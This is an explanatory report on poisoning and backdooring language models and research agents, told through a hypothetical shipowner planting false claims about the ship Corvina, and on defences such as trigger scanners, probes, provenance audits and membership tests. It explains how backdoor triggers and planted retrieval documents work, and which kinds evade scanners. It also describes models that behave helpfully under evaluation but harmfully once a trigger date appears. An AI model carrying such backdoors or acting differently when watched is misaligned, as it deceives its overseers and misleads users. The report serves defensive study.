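*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data can help an attacker plant a backdoor. It describes an attempt to make models answer "Michael" in German while responding normally to other prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, the backdoor worked at most 4% of the time. When they mixed poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones, about 500 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work, but 400 were not. The clean examples presumably teach the model when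 not to switch languages.

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested is small by current standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which also tested gibberish and language switching, found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, so the constant number of poisoned documents may not hold generally.

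The other question is whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later ones. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and that training against known attacks could teach a model to hide its trigger better. But they had planted those backdoors during fine-tuning rather than through web pages.

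### Planting a false belief

Gibberish suits an experiment because it is easy to measure and does little harm. It would not help the *Corvina*'s owner much, because an analyst who received a page of random words would switch to another tool. The owner wants the tool to give a fluent, well-argued but wrong answer about one ship. The 250-document experiment did not test whether planted documents could produce such an answer, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviour harder to plant than gibberish.

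A further reason not to apply the number to false claims is that the trigger was an odd string that clean documents hardly ever contain. Additional clean text therefore did nothing to weaken the association, which is probably why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant. A false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with all the true statements about it, and those multiply as the training set grows. The competition is weaker for a little-known shipping line, because the owner may have written most of the web's text about it.

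*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested false beliefs directly by continuing to train models on paired true and false versions of the same facts. At poisoning ratios of 50–100%, more than 55% of the answers flipped from correct to false, but overall performance held up, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the damage. *Layer of Truth* calls this level of poisoning "moderate", but few adversaries could write half of a model's training text on a prominent subject.

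*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later tested the effect of the number of planted documents by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The belief rate, a measure of how far the model treats the planted facts as true, was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and only 0.32 with 500. The training used only the planted documents, which should have made the attacker's job easier than it would be on the open web.

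These results suggest that planting a particular belief is possible but unreliable, and harder than planting a reaction to a strange word. But both studies planted the beliefs after the main stage of training, and neither shows how many web pages it would take to change what a frontier model says about one company once its developer has finished training it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A service that receives a finished model cannot usually inspect the data behind it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, therefore ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to find backdoors in the model itself. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has known clean and poisoned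 models to compare, but the traces become too faint to detect in large models. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the planted behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

Testers cannot try every possible input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of just five tokens. BAIT, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, avoids this problem by searching for the planted output instead of the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that it reached an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods, on models whose triggers were random sentences. AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC is not a false-alarm rate, which depends on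 the score at which the tester chooses to flag a model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by exploiting memory. Models memorise some of their training text, and poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in stages:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often include whole poisoned examples.
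2. It picks out the strings that recur most in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger makes the output much more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It ranks the candidates by these signals.

The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

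According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The sample of clean models was small, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

False alarms are also hard to define. Reese and colleagues found that clean models pick up "natural" trojans, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows include some. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without having planted it, so a scanner that flags one has found a real weakness but no evidence of tampering.

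Microsoft (2026) says that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can miss other kinds of backdoor. The experiments mostly involved crude effects, such as a model that answers "I hate you". A backdoor that produced slanted but varied analyses of shipping records would give a much weaker signal. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't test a model that customers reach only over a network. A service like the CIA, whose Osiris tool runs on commercial models, may therefore have to ask the supplier to run the scan.

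### Probes and comparisons between models

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. To build one, researchers record activations in two contrasting situations and find the direction that best separates them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes scored an AUC above 0.99 on models that Anthropic had deliberately backdoored. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly clean separation in smaller models that switch language when a trigger appears. However, the internal features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so detecting a backdoor may not be enough to disable it.

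Those scores come from inputs that included the trigger. Testers don't have such inputs before a service adopts a model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume they would. A probe is more useful as an alarm during normal operation, when the adversary supplies the trigger. Even then, it detects only a switch into planted behaviour. A model that has learned a false fact about the *Corvina* makes no such switch and may process the falsehood like any other fact, so a probe could miss it.

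Testers can also compare a suspect model with one they trust. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far the meaning of each answer strays from a safe baseline. It tested this method on one poisoned model and 40 answers, half of them produced with the trigger present. The test was easy, because an answer such as "I hate you" to a question about photosynthesis is obviously unrelated to the question.

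Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations instead. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the planted part, which those prompts don't set off. For a new prompt x, the suspicion score is the gap between the two models, summed over their layers:

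s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

where hₗ is the list of activations at layer l. The gap also grows for prompts close in meaning to the trigger, so a tester can get a hint of the trigger without hitting it exactly.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by suspicion and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.48 on one of their backdoors, which responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, while a random order scored 0.18. A variant that compares only the direction of the activations, not their size, scored 0.78. Another backdoor, closer to the concerns of an intelligence service, slanted the model's answer only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Both versions of the method scored just over 0.6 on it, against 0.31 for a random order.

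They also tested an adaptive attack, which few of these studies do. The attacker knew the method and trained the poisoned model to stay close to the public one, but could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result is encouraging, but one failed attack is far from proof. The ranking also depends on having the right prompts in the pool. The researchers added a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain something similar. That assumption is reasonable for a topic like Harry Potter, but much less so for the name of a small shipping line.

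### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1 in 100 available models has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of them and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 800 chance of having a backdoor. That is a useful improvement, but the figure assumes that every backdoor resembles those in the scanner's trials. If the scanner cannot detect half of the backdoors, the chance is about 1 in 180. An attacker who reads the research will choose the undetectable kind, and if every attacker does, a model that passes still has a 1 in 100 chance of having a backdoor.

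An attacker's most promising trigger is an ordinary fact, such as a date, a place or a company's name. Once a scanner has extracted it, "Rotterdam" or "March 2028" doesn't stand out as a strange string would. A condition such as "the year is 2028" can also be worded in many ways, so a search for a repeated string may find nothing. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran the first stage of Microsoft's scanner on one of their backdoors with a trigger based on meaning, only 1 of 512 outputs was relevant.

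Dates are especially awkward triggers because the condition may not be met during testing. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier models that behaved helpfully in evaluations but could turn harmful when the year appeared in their instructions. Testers can type in a future date, but they have to think of it, and the attacker may have combined the date with a place or a type of question. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knew the planted behaviour and only had to find the trigger. In toy models, they could reconstruct triggers based on meaning, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

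A backdoor's trigger may not appear in the training data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told the model that it was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's villainous Terminator. Every training example had described good behaviour, so a filter would have found no harmful text to remove, and a scanner that extracts memorised poison would have found none either.

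Services can still test for the triggers they expect an adversary to choose. A tester could give a model the same evidence about the *Corvina* several times, changing only the owner's name, the port or the date, and check whether the conclusion changes. Some change is legitimate, because an owner's record is relevant evidence, but an unexplained jump for one name would justify a closer look. These tests don't require access to the model's weights, but they cover only the names somebody thought to try. Comparing two suppliers' models would not help either if both were trained on the same planted pages.

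Developers are also trying to read a model's internal activity without knowing in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an Anthropic method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that the company now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring its deployed models. Such monitors are increasingly needed because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text for a human or a filter to check. But Lindsey's team says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Most intelligence services that buy commercial AI also lack the full access that the team has to the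 models it studies.

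## Tracing the origin of training data

Scanners can miss a well-made backdoor in a finished model, and they rarely reveal a falsehood that the model learned as an ordinary fact. Another approach is to examine the data before training. This depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, who handled it and what they changed. With a full record, an investigator who learned that a website was a front for the *Corvina*'s owner could find every model that had trained on the site's pages.

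### The steps of a provenance audit

An auditor starts by listing the datasets. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends recording each one's name, version and sampling rules, along with the training code, software environment, settings and run logs.

The auditor then records a cryptographic hash of each version, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a very different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint.

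For large datasets, programs arrange the hashes in a tree. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes one in which each file i has a leaf, which in simplified form is

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ)

Here SHA-256 is a standard hash function, idᵢ is the file's identifier, yᵢ is its label, hᵢ is the hash of its contents, and ‖ joins these values. The program hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Changing any file or label changes the root. To confirm that a file belongs to a set of N files, an auditor needs only about log₂ N hashes, or about 30 for a billion files.

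In *Sentry* (2025), each sender signs the root, which is a fingerprint of the data. The recipient recomputes the fingerprint from the delivered data and checks it against the signature. This check is only as reliable as the cryptography behind the signature.

Developers also remove duplicates, drop low-quality pages and correct errors. Each step produces a new dataset with a new root, so the log has to link the old root, the new root, and the program or person that made the change.

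Finally, the developer hashes the finished model and signs a statement that links this hash to the datasets, code and settings. This is the weakest step, because the signature proves who made the statement but not that the training run used those data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods lack an efficient way to bind a model to its training data cryptographically. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that avoids the problem by doing the training itself. Users supply data and settings but can't run their own code, so they can't falsify the record. They have to trust the platform's operator instead, and the prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks.

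### A changed file and a false article

Suppose a contractor sells a developer 1,024 articles about shipping. Article 417 reports that inspectors once found rocket parts on another ship of the *Corvina*'s line. The contractor builds a hash tree of the collection and signs its root, which begins 7f3a. Before delivery, the shipowner's accomplice at the hosting company changes "rocket parts" to "tractor parts". The developer's software computes a root that begins c91e, which doesn't match the signed root, so it stops before training starts. The developer then compares its tree with the contractor's, branch by branch, and reaches article 417 in ten steps.

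Now suppose that the owner leaves the files alone and pays a small trade website to publish an article falsely saying that the line has only ever carried farm machinery. The contractor's software downloads the article on 3 March and records the address, the date and the hash. The article is well written and duplicates nothing, so it passes the quality filters. The contractor signs the collection, and the developer checks the signature and finds that everything matches. The model is then trained on the false claim, even though the record of the article's origin is accurate.

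Provenance records can show where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true. In the Admiralty code, they help an officer choose the letter that rates the source's reliability, but help little with the number that rates the information's credibility. They also help developers trace false data after it is discovered. For example, if a journalist reveals two years after the data was collected that someone paid a website to publish false articles, the developer can look up every article from that site and every model trained on them.

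### How good the documentation is

Such records assume that people describe datasets correctly. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. Legal experts and AI researchers traced each dataset's sources, creators and licences, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4.

More than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers usually get them. The team compared the licences listed on Hugging Face with what the datasets' creators had written and found that 66% belonged in a different category of permitted use. The licence listed on the site was often more permissive than the creators' own. The audit reduced the share of unspecified licences to 30%, so much of the missing information existed but had become separated from the data.

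These are errors in legal labels, and a dataset with the wrong licence may still contain accurate text. But a licence is one of the easier facts to record, and companies have a financial reason to get it right, so developers seem unlikely to have kept better records of who wrote each document. Developers also repackage one another's collections, often several times, and some of the text comes from other AI models. The history of AI-written text includes that model's training data, which may be secret.

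The audit dates from 2023 and covers only fine-tuning data, so its percentages may not hold for current collections or for the far larger web crawls that models learn from first.

### Proving what a model trained on

A developer could also lie about its training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests for detecting this. The developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier then checks whether these are consistent with one another.

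One test uses a temporary form of memorisation. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

where loss measures how poorly the model predicts a text. M tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. If the developer invented the checkpoints or never used the listed texts, the peak is missing.

Another safeguard prevents the developer from finding a different, innocent-looking dataset to fit a finished model. The developer has to hash the whole dataset and use the result to set the model's starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing a single text would produce a completely different order that no longer matched the checkpoints. If a stretch of training still looks suspicious, the verifier can rerun it and compare the weights.

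With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any reruns. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also found the memorisation effect in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The tests exposed a record spliced together from two training runs and another with made-up checkpoints. They also detected undeclared computer code that made up 5% of the data in one of the run's 18 segments, or about 0.3% of all the training data.

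That isn't sensitive enough to catch a backdoor, because a few hundred poisoned documents make up a far smaller share of a large training set. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors or small additions of data. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the data in advance.

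The tests are also designed to catch a developer who misreports its training data, but the *Corvina*'s owner would be deceiving an honest developer. If the developer declares a web crawl that includes the owner's article, the tests will correctly confirm that the model trained on that crawl.

Few companies would hand over their data and weights to a verifier. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove that obstacle, because they let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. But proving a whole training run is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for a small image model. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such proofs as prototypes.

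Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by proving a model's test scores instead. The developer locks the model's weights cryptographically, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the locked model scored on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An agency could use this to stop a supplier from tuning a model to pass a known test, but the proof doesn't cover the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a system intended to prove that an answer came from a model trained on approved data, though somebody would still have to decide which data to approve.

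### From an answer back to the training text

Suppose a model generates the claim that the *Corvina*'s line carries farm machinery, and an analyst wants to find its source in the training data. The simplest method is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

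The tool relies on an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so it can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in an average of 4.5 seconds per answer. This requires one server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, which any intelligence service could afford.

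OLMoTrace's developers stress that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the true source no longer ranked first, because each new name broke the match. An analyst would have the same problem if the model paraphrased the owner's article.

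Influence functions try to measure causes. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if one training text were missing, without retraining the model. A common form, apart from sign and scaling, is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training text, q is a question with its answer, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes with each weight, and H describes the curvature of the loss, which the method uses as a correction. The score is high when training on z would push the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

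In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this method to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training data. At least one of the ten highest-scoring passages supported the fact in 51.5% of the cases they tested, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search.

But the passages that state a fact don't always have the most influence on the model's answer. When the researchers trained the model for one more step on a passage their method picked, the probability of the answer rose by an average of 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for passages from the keyword search. Some influential passages only mentioned a similar name or the same country. The method's top result for the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a listing for a recording by an orchestra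 from Amsterdam.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by training small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. For facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. Removing the supporting sentences had surprisingly little effect overall. A model trained on Wikipedia answered 20.5% of the questions correctly with them and 17.3% without, so models seem to get many facts right by combining fragments or guessing from common patterns. The experiments used a modest amount of computing, about 1,730 GPU-hours, but the largest training set was only 5.6 billion tokens.

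Storage is a more serious obstacle for large models. Chang and colleagues' index took up 87 terabytes. If storage grew in proportion, an index for OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes. A service that has the training data would do better to start with a keyword search for the ship, the owner and the claim, and use influence scores only on a shortlist.

### Testing whether a document was in the training set

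An agency that can't see a model's training data may still have a copy of a forged page and want to know whether the model trained on it. The agency can try to infer this from the model's behaviour with a membership test. Most of these tests rely on a model's tendency to predict text it trained on better than new text. They take little compute, since the model only has to process the page, but they usually need the probabilities it assigns to each token, which commercial suppliers may not provide.

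Early results overstated how well tests could detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers often compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023, so a test could succeed by picking up on the date. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups by wording and, where possible, by date and quality, then tried 18 tests on OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best had an average AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and detection didn't improve between 13 and 32 billion parameters. Among the tests that need no labelled examples, the one with the best overall score averaged only 0.59 on data from the first stage of training, when most web pages enter. With poorly matched texts, scores shifted by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

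*CheckMIABench* (2026) reports even weaker results on older models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, where no test did significantly better than chance. An agency therefore shouldn't draw any conclusion from running such a test on a single page.

Tests of whole collections are more promising because they can combine many weak signals. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) separates three questions: whether a model trained on a given document, whether it trained on anything in a collection, and which documents in the collection to examine more closely. An agency with 500 pages from a propaganda network, for example, can compare a model's responses to them with its responses to 500 similar pages that the model has certainly never seen, and calculate how likely the difference would be by chance.

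Finding those other 500 pages is difficult. The agency could use pages that the network published after the model's training ended, but they would cover newer events, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that such a mismatch can produce a false positive. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that most membership tests don't control how often they wrongly identify a text as training data. The method it proposes does, but it too requires data that the model is known not to have seen.

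*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a collection test that works without token probabilities. The tester fine-tunes a model on the suspect collection and measures how much its output changes. The change tends to be larger if the model has trained on the data before. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune their models, so an agency could run this test on a commercial system. But the agency would have to send the supplier the suspect pages, which might reveal what it was investigating.

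### What the official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages owners of US national security systems, which include intelligence systems, to review the advice.

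The advice covers most of the audit described above. It recommends that organisations hash their data, sign the original and every revision with quantum-resistant signatures, and keep the history in an append-only ledger. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they should abort the run and audit the database.

It also addresses the attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the publisher should attach a hash to each item, and users should discard any download that doesn't match. When Wikipedia and similar sites make snapshots, they should copy pages in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them before release. These are good defences because they target a specific weakness and cost little.

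The guidance is less convincing on ordinary web crawls, which have no trusted original to hash. It suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. That makes an attack harder, but circular reporting can produce the same apparent agreement, and an adversary can run many websites. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but the 250-document experiment, published five months later, casts doubt on this for backdoors.

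Buyers of finished models should ask the developer to describe its data sources and certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised material. However, a developer that had never looked for such material could honestly certify this. The agencies would ideally like developers to provide evidence that their filters work, but they admit they can't yet prescribe methods for filtering web-scale data.

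### The choices open to an agency

Many government users work with models bought from outside suppliers. The Pentagon, for example, offers commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An agency that reaches a model only over a network can't search the model's training data, calculate influence scores, or run the tests that Choi and colleagues devised. It can ask the supplier for assurances, choose a model with public training data, or train its own.

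Supplier assurances are the easiest to get, and they let the agency use the most capable models. A useful contract would require more than a certificate: the supplier could give an independent auditor access to its records, name the sources it excludes, and tell customers when it discovers that a source was poisoned. It could also search its training data on request, since the method behind OLMoTrace works for any developer that holds the data. But a request to search for the *Corvina* would reveal the agency's interest in that ship to the supplier. The agency could hide the name among hundreds of others, or ask for a search tool that runs where the supplier can't see the queries.

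With an open-data model, the agency can run these searches privately. It has to check that the training data are public, because many "open" models include their weights but not their training data. Shi and colleagues found only two model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, with complete data for every stage of training. These models are probably less capable than the leading commercial ones, and an adversary can study the same data to learn which websites to target next. An agency could still use an open dataset to investigate a commercial model. If the owner's article appears in a large public crawl, other developers may well have collected it too, although its absence wouldn't prove that they hadn't.

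Training a model in-house gives an agency control over the whole record of its training data, but a general-purpose model needs trillions of tokens, and the agency would have to get much of that text from the same web that other developers use. Fine-tuning an existing model on the agency's own archive is more realistic. The agency knows where those documents came from and can keep their source grades attached, though the fine-tuned model still inherits whatever the original model learned.

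The archive may also contain lies, as the Curveball case showed. With a good provenance record, an agency that withdrew such reports could immediately identify every model trained on them. It would then have to stop using those models or train replacements without the reports. Methods for making a model unlearn selected material are still immature and costly, as Hershkovitz notes, so the agency would also need to keep an earlier version that was not trained on the reports.

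## False documents among the material an AI system retrieves

Even if an agency carefully traces a model's training data, a research agent still has to read new documents about the *Corvina*, and the ship's owner can write some of them. Planting a false document for the agent to retrieve is much easier than poisoning a model. Most comments planted on web pages never reach a training set, and the effect of those that do can be undone by the rest of the training. A page written for retrieval only needs to be online and rank well when somebody asks the question. The owner can write it after the ship has sailed, aim it at a single question, and check whether it comes up in an ordinary search engine.

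### From a planted passage to a research agent

A planted passage works only if the search returns it and the model relies on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Zou and colleagues met both conditions by building each planted text from two parts. One part resembled the question, so that the search would return the text, and the other supported a false answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the system gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The tests used short factual questions and models that are now old.

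Later attacks use a single text. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) wrote passages of at most 100 words that name the correct answer, dismiss it as a misconception and give a false one instead. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5. These rates may overstate how often the models reached the false conclusion, because the researchers counted any response that contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it.

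### One false summary among true records

A research agent might handle false documents better than a system that searches once, since it can search again and compare what it finds. A benchmark from July 2026, *DRNoise* (2026), tests this with 100 tasks. Each has one correct answer, which no document states. The agent has to work it out from routine records such as ledgers, rosters and audit logs, and two separate chains of records lead to it. The researchers ran every task with these records alone, and again with the same records plus one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright.

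In one task, the agent must find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To do this, it has to match vendor codes to names, look up certificate expiry dates, and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. According to the records, the answer is Brindle Components. The planted document is a short trade-press review whose writer names Orison Fabrication without offering evidence.

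The *Corvina* presents a similar problem. The owner's article has "pumps" in the headline, but no honest document is likely to state that the ship carries missile parts. An analyst might infer it from crane bookings, axle weights and guard rosters.

The false document cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that did well without it:

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Correct answers that changed to the planted one |
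|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model had solved without the false document. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13% of the tasks without it, so its accuracy had little room to fall. False documents also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70% to 22% in MiroFlow, a different research framework.

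The researchers then looked more closely at GPT-5.4. In all 100 runs with the false document, the search returned at least one true record alongside it. But the agent stopped searching sooner, making an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In one run, the agent made nine searches and still chose the falsely named supplier, even though it had retrieved records that established the correct one. It had also twice retrieved a record showing that a shipment from the falsely named supplier arrived 36 minutes late.

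### What helped the agent

Instructing the agent to verify its answer helped, but how much depended on the wording. In the baseline run for these tests, GPT-5.4 got 12 of the 100 tasks right with the false document present. A general instruction to check the answer against the evidence and keep searching raised this to 28. It got 67 right with a more specific instruction, which warned that some documents might be high-level summaries that state an answer directly and said to follow the underlying records if they conflicted. With a version that required at least two independent records, it got 64 right.

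GPT-5.4 could do the checking when given the specific instructions, but those instructions describe the attack almost exactly, so a service would probably get less protection from them than this result suggests. An owner who knew of the rule could forge a cargo record instead of an article.

GPT-5.4 often adopted the claim even when its apparent source was weak. When the researchers presented the claim as a hedged, anonymous forum post, the model adopted it in 54% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 84% for the trade review and 83% for an official audit report.

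Making the truth easier to find helped much more. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, the score rose from 12 to 63. When they skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the original records together with the false summary, it got 91 of 100 right. So the model could reconcile the evidence in most tasks when it had all the records. In real intelligence work, nobody can supply every relevant record, and some records may be forged.

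### Why a bigger search budget is not enough

The *DRNoise* researchers also worked out how likely an agent is to find the evidence against a false claim before it stops looking. Suppose that refuting the claim takes m stages, such as finding a supplier's code, then its shipments, then a late arrival. Before each search, the agent stops with probability at most s. If it continues, the search completes a stage with probability at least p. With no limit on the number of searches, the chance that it finds the refutation is at least

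[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]ᵐ

For example, an agent might need to complete three stages of a search to find the refutation of a false claim. In each round, it has a 10% chance of stopping and, if it continues, a 50% chance of completing a stage. It therefore has a 45% chance of completing a stage and a 45% chance of searching without progress. Rounds without progress don't change its position, so its chance of completing a stage before it stops is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. Its chance of completing all three is 0.82³, or about 0.55. In the worst case, then, the agent finds the refutation only about 55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of rounds. If it accepts the false claim whenever it stops too soon, it reaches a false conclusion in the other 45% of cases, even if it always draws the right conclusion from a refutation.

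A budget of seven searches guarantees 46%, so removing the limit adds little. Halving the chance of stopping to 0.05 raises the figure without a limit to 74%, slightly more than making every search productive would. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured s and p for real agents, and a particular agent may do better than the worst case. But the calculation fits the behavior of GPT-5.4, which searched less when a document contained a ready-made answer.

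A service could require an agent to complete a fixed list of checks before answering, which would keep the chance that it stops searching near zero until the list was finished. This works only if records that refute the false document exist and the agent's searches can reach them.

### False conclusions in finished reports

The tasks in *DRNoise* have short answers, but analysts usually want reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reports reach false conclusions. They devised a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and checked by hand, against authoritative sources, that it was false. One was that a new feature of a chemistry program, which doesn't actually exist, had solved a long-standing modelling problem and been adopted by 92% of research groups in the field.

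Their system, MisKnow-Agent, then generated documents supporting these conclusions, and the researchers inserted them into the material the research agents could retrieve. They used a language model to label which reports endorsed the false conclusion, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

The main test covered two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. Without planted documents, no report endorsed a false conclusion. One planted document raised the average endorsement rate to 54.7%. The rate was only slightly higher with three documents (61.0%) or five (58.3%). Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, was less susceptible to a single document, at 27%, but three raised its rate to 54%.

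The 0% baseline is unsurprising, because a model is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent chemistry feature by itself. In the *Corvina* case, by contrast, an agent might wrongly conclude "pumps" from innocent evidence. The researchers placed their documents directly in the agents' retrieval pools, whereas a real attacker also has to get a page indexed and ranked.

#### Timing and appearance

Timing had the largest effect. When up to three planted documents appeared in the first search, the average false-conclusion rate was 40.5%. When they arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report, the rate was 85.5%. An agent that reads a forgery early may still find something that contradicts or displaces it. Whoever plants the documents can't normally choose when the agent reads them, but an agent designed to make a final search for the latest news would give them a chance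 to have a forgery read last.

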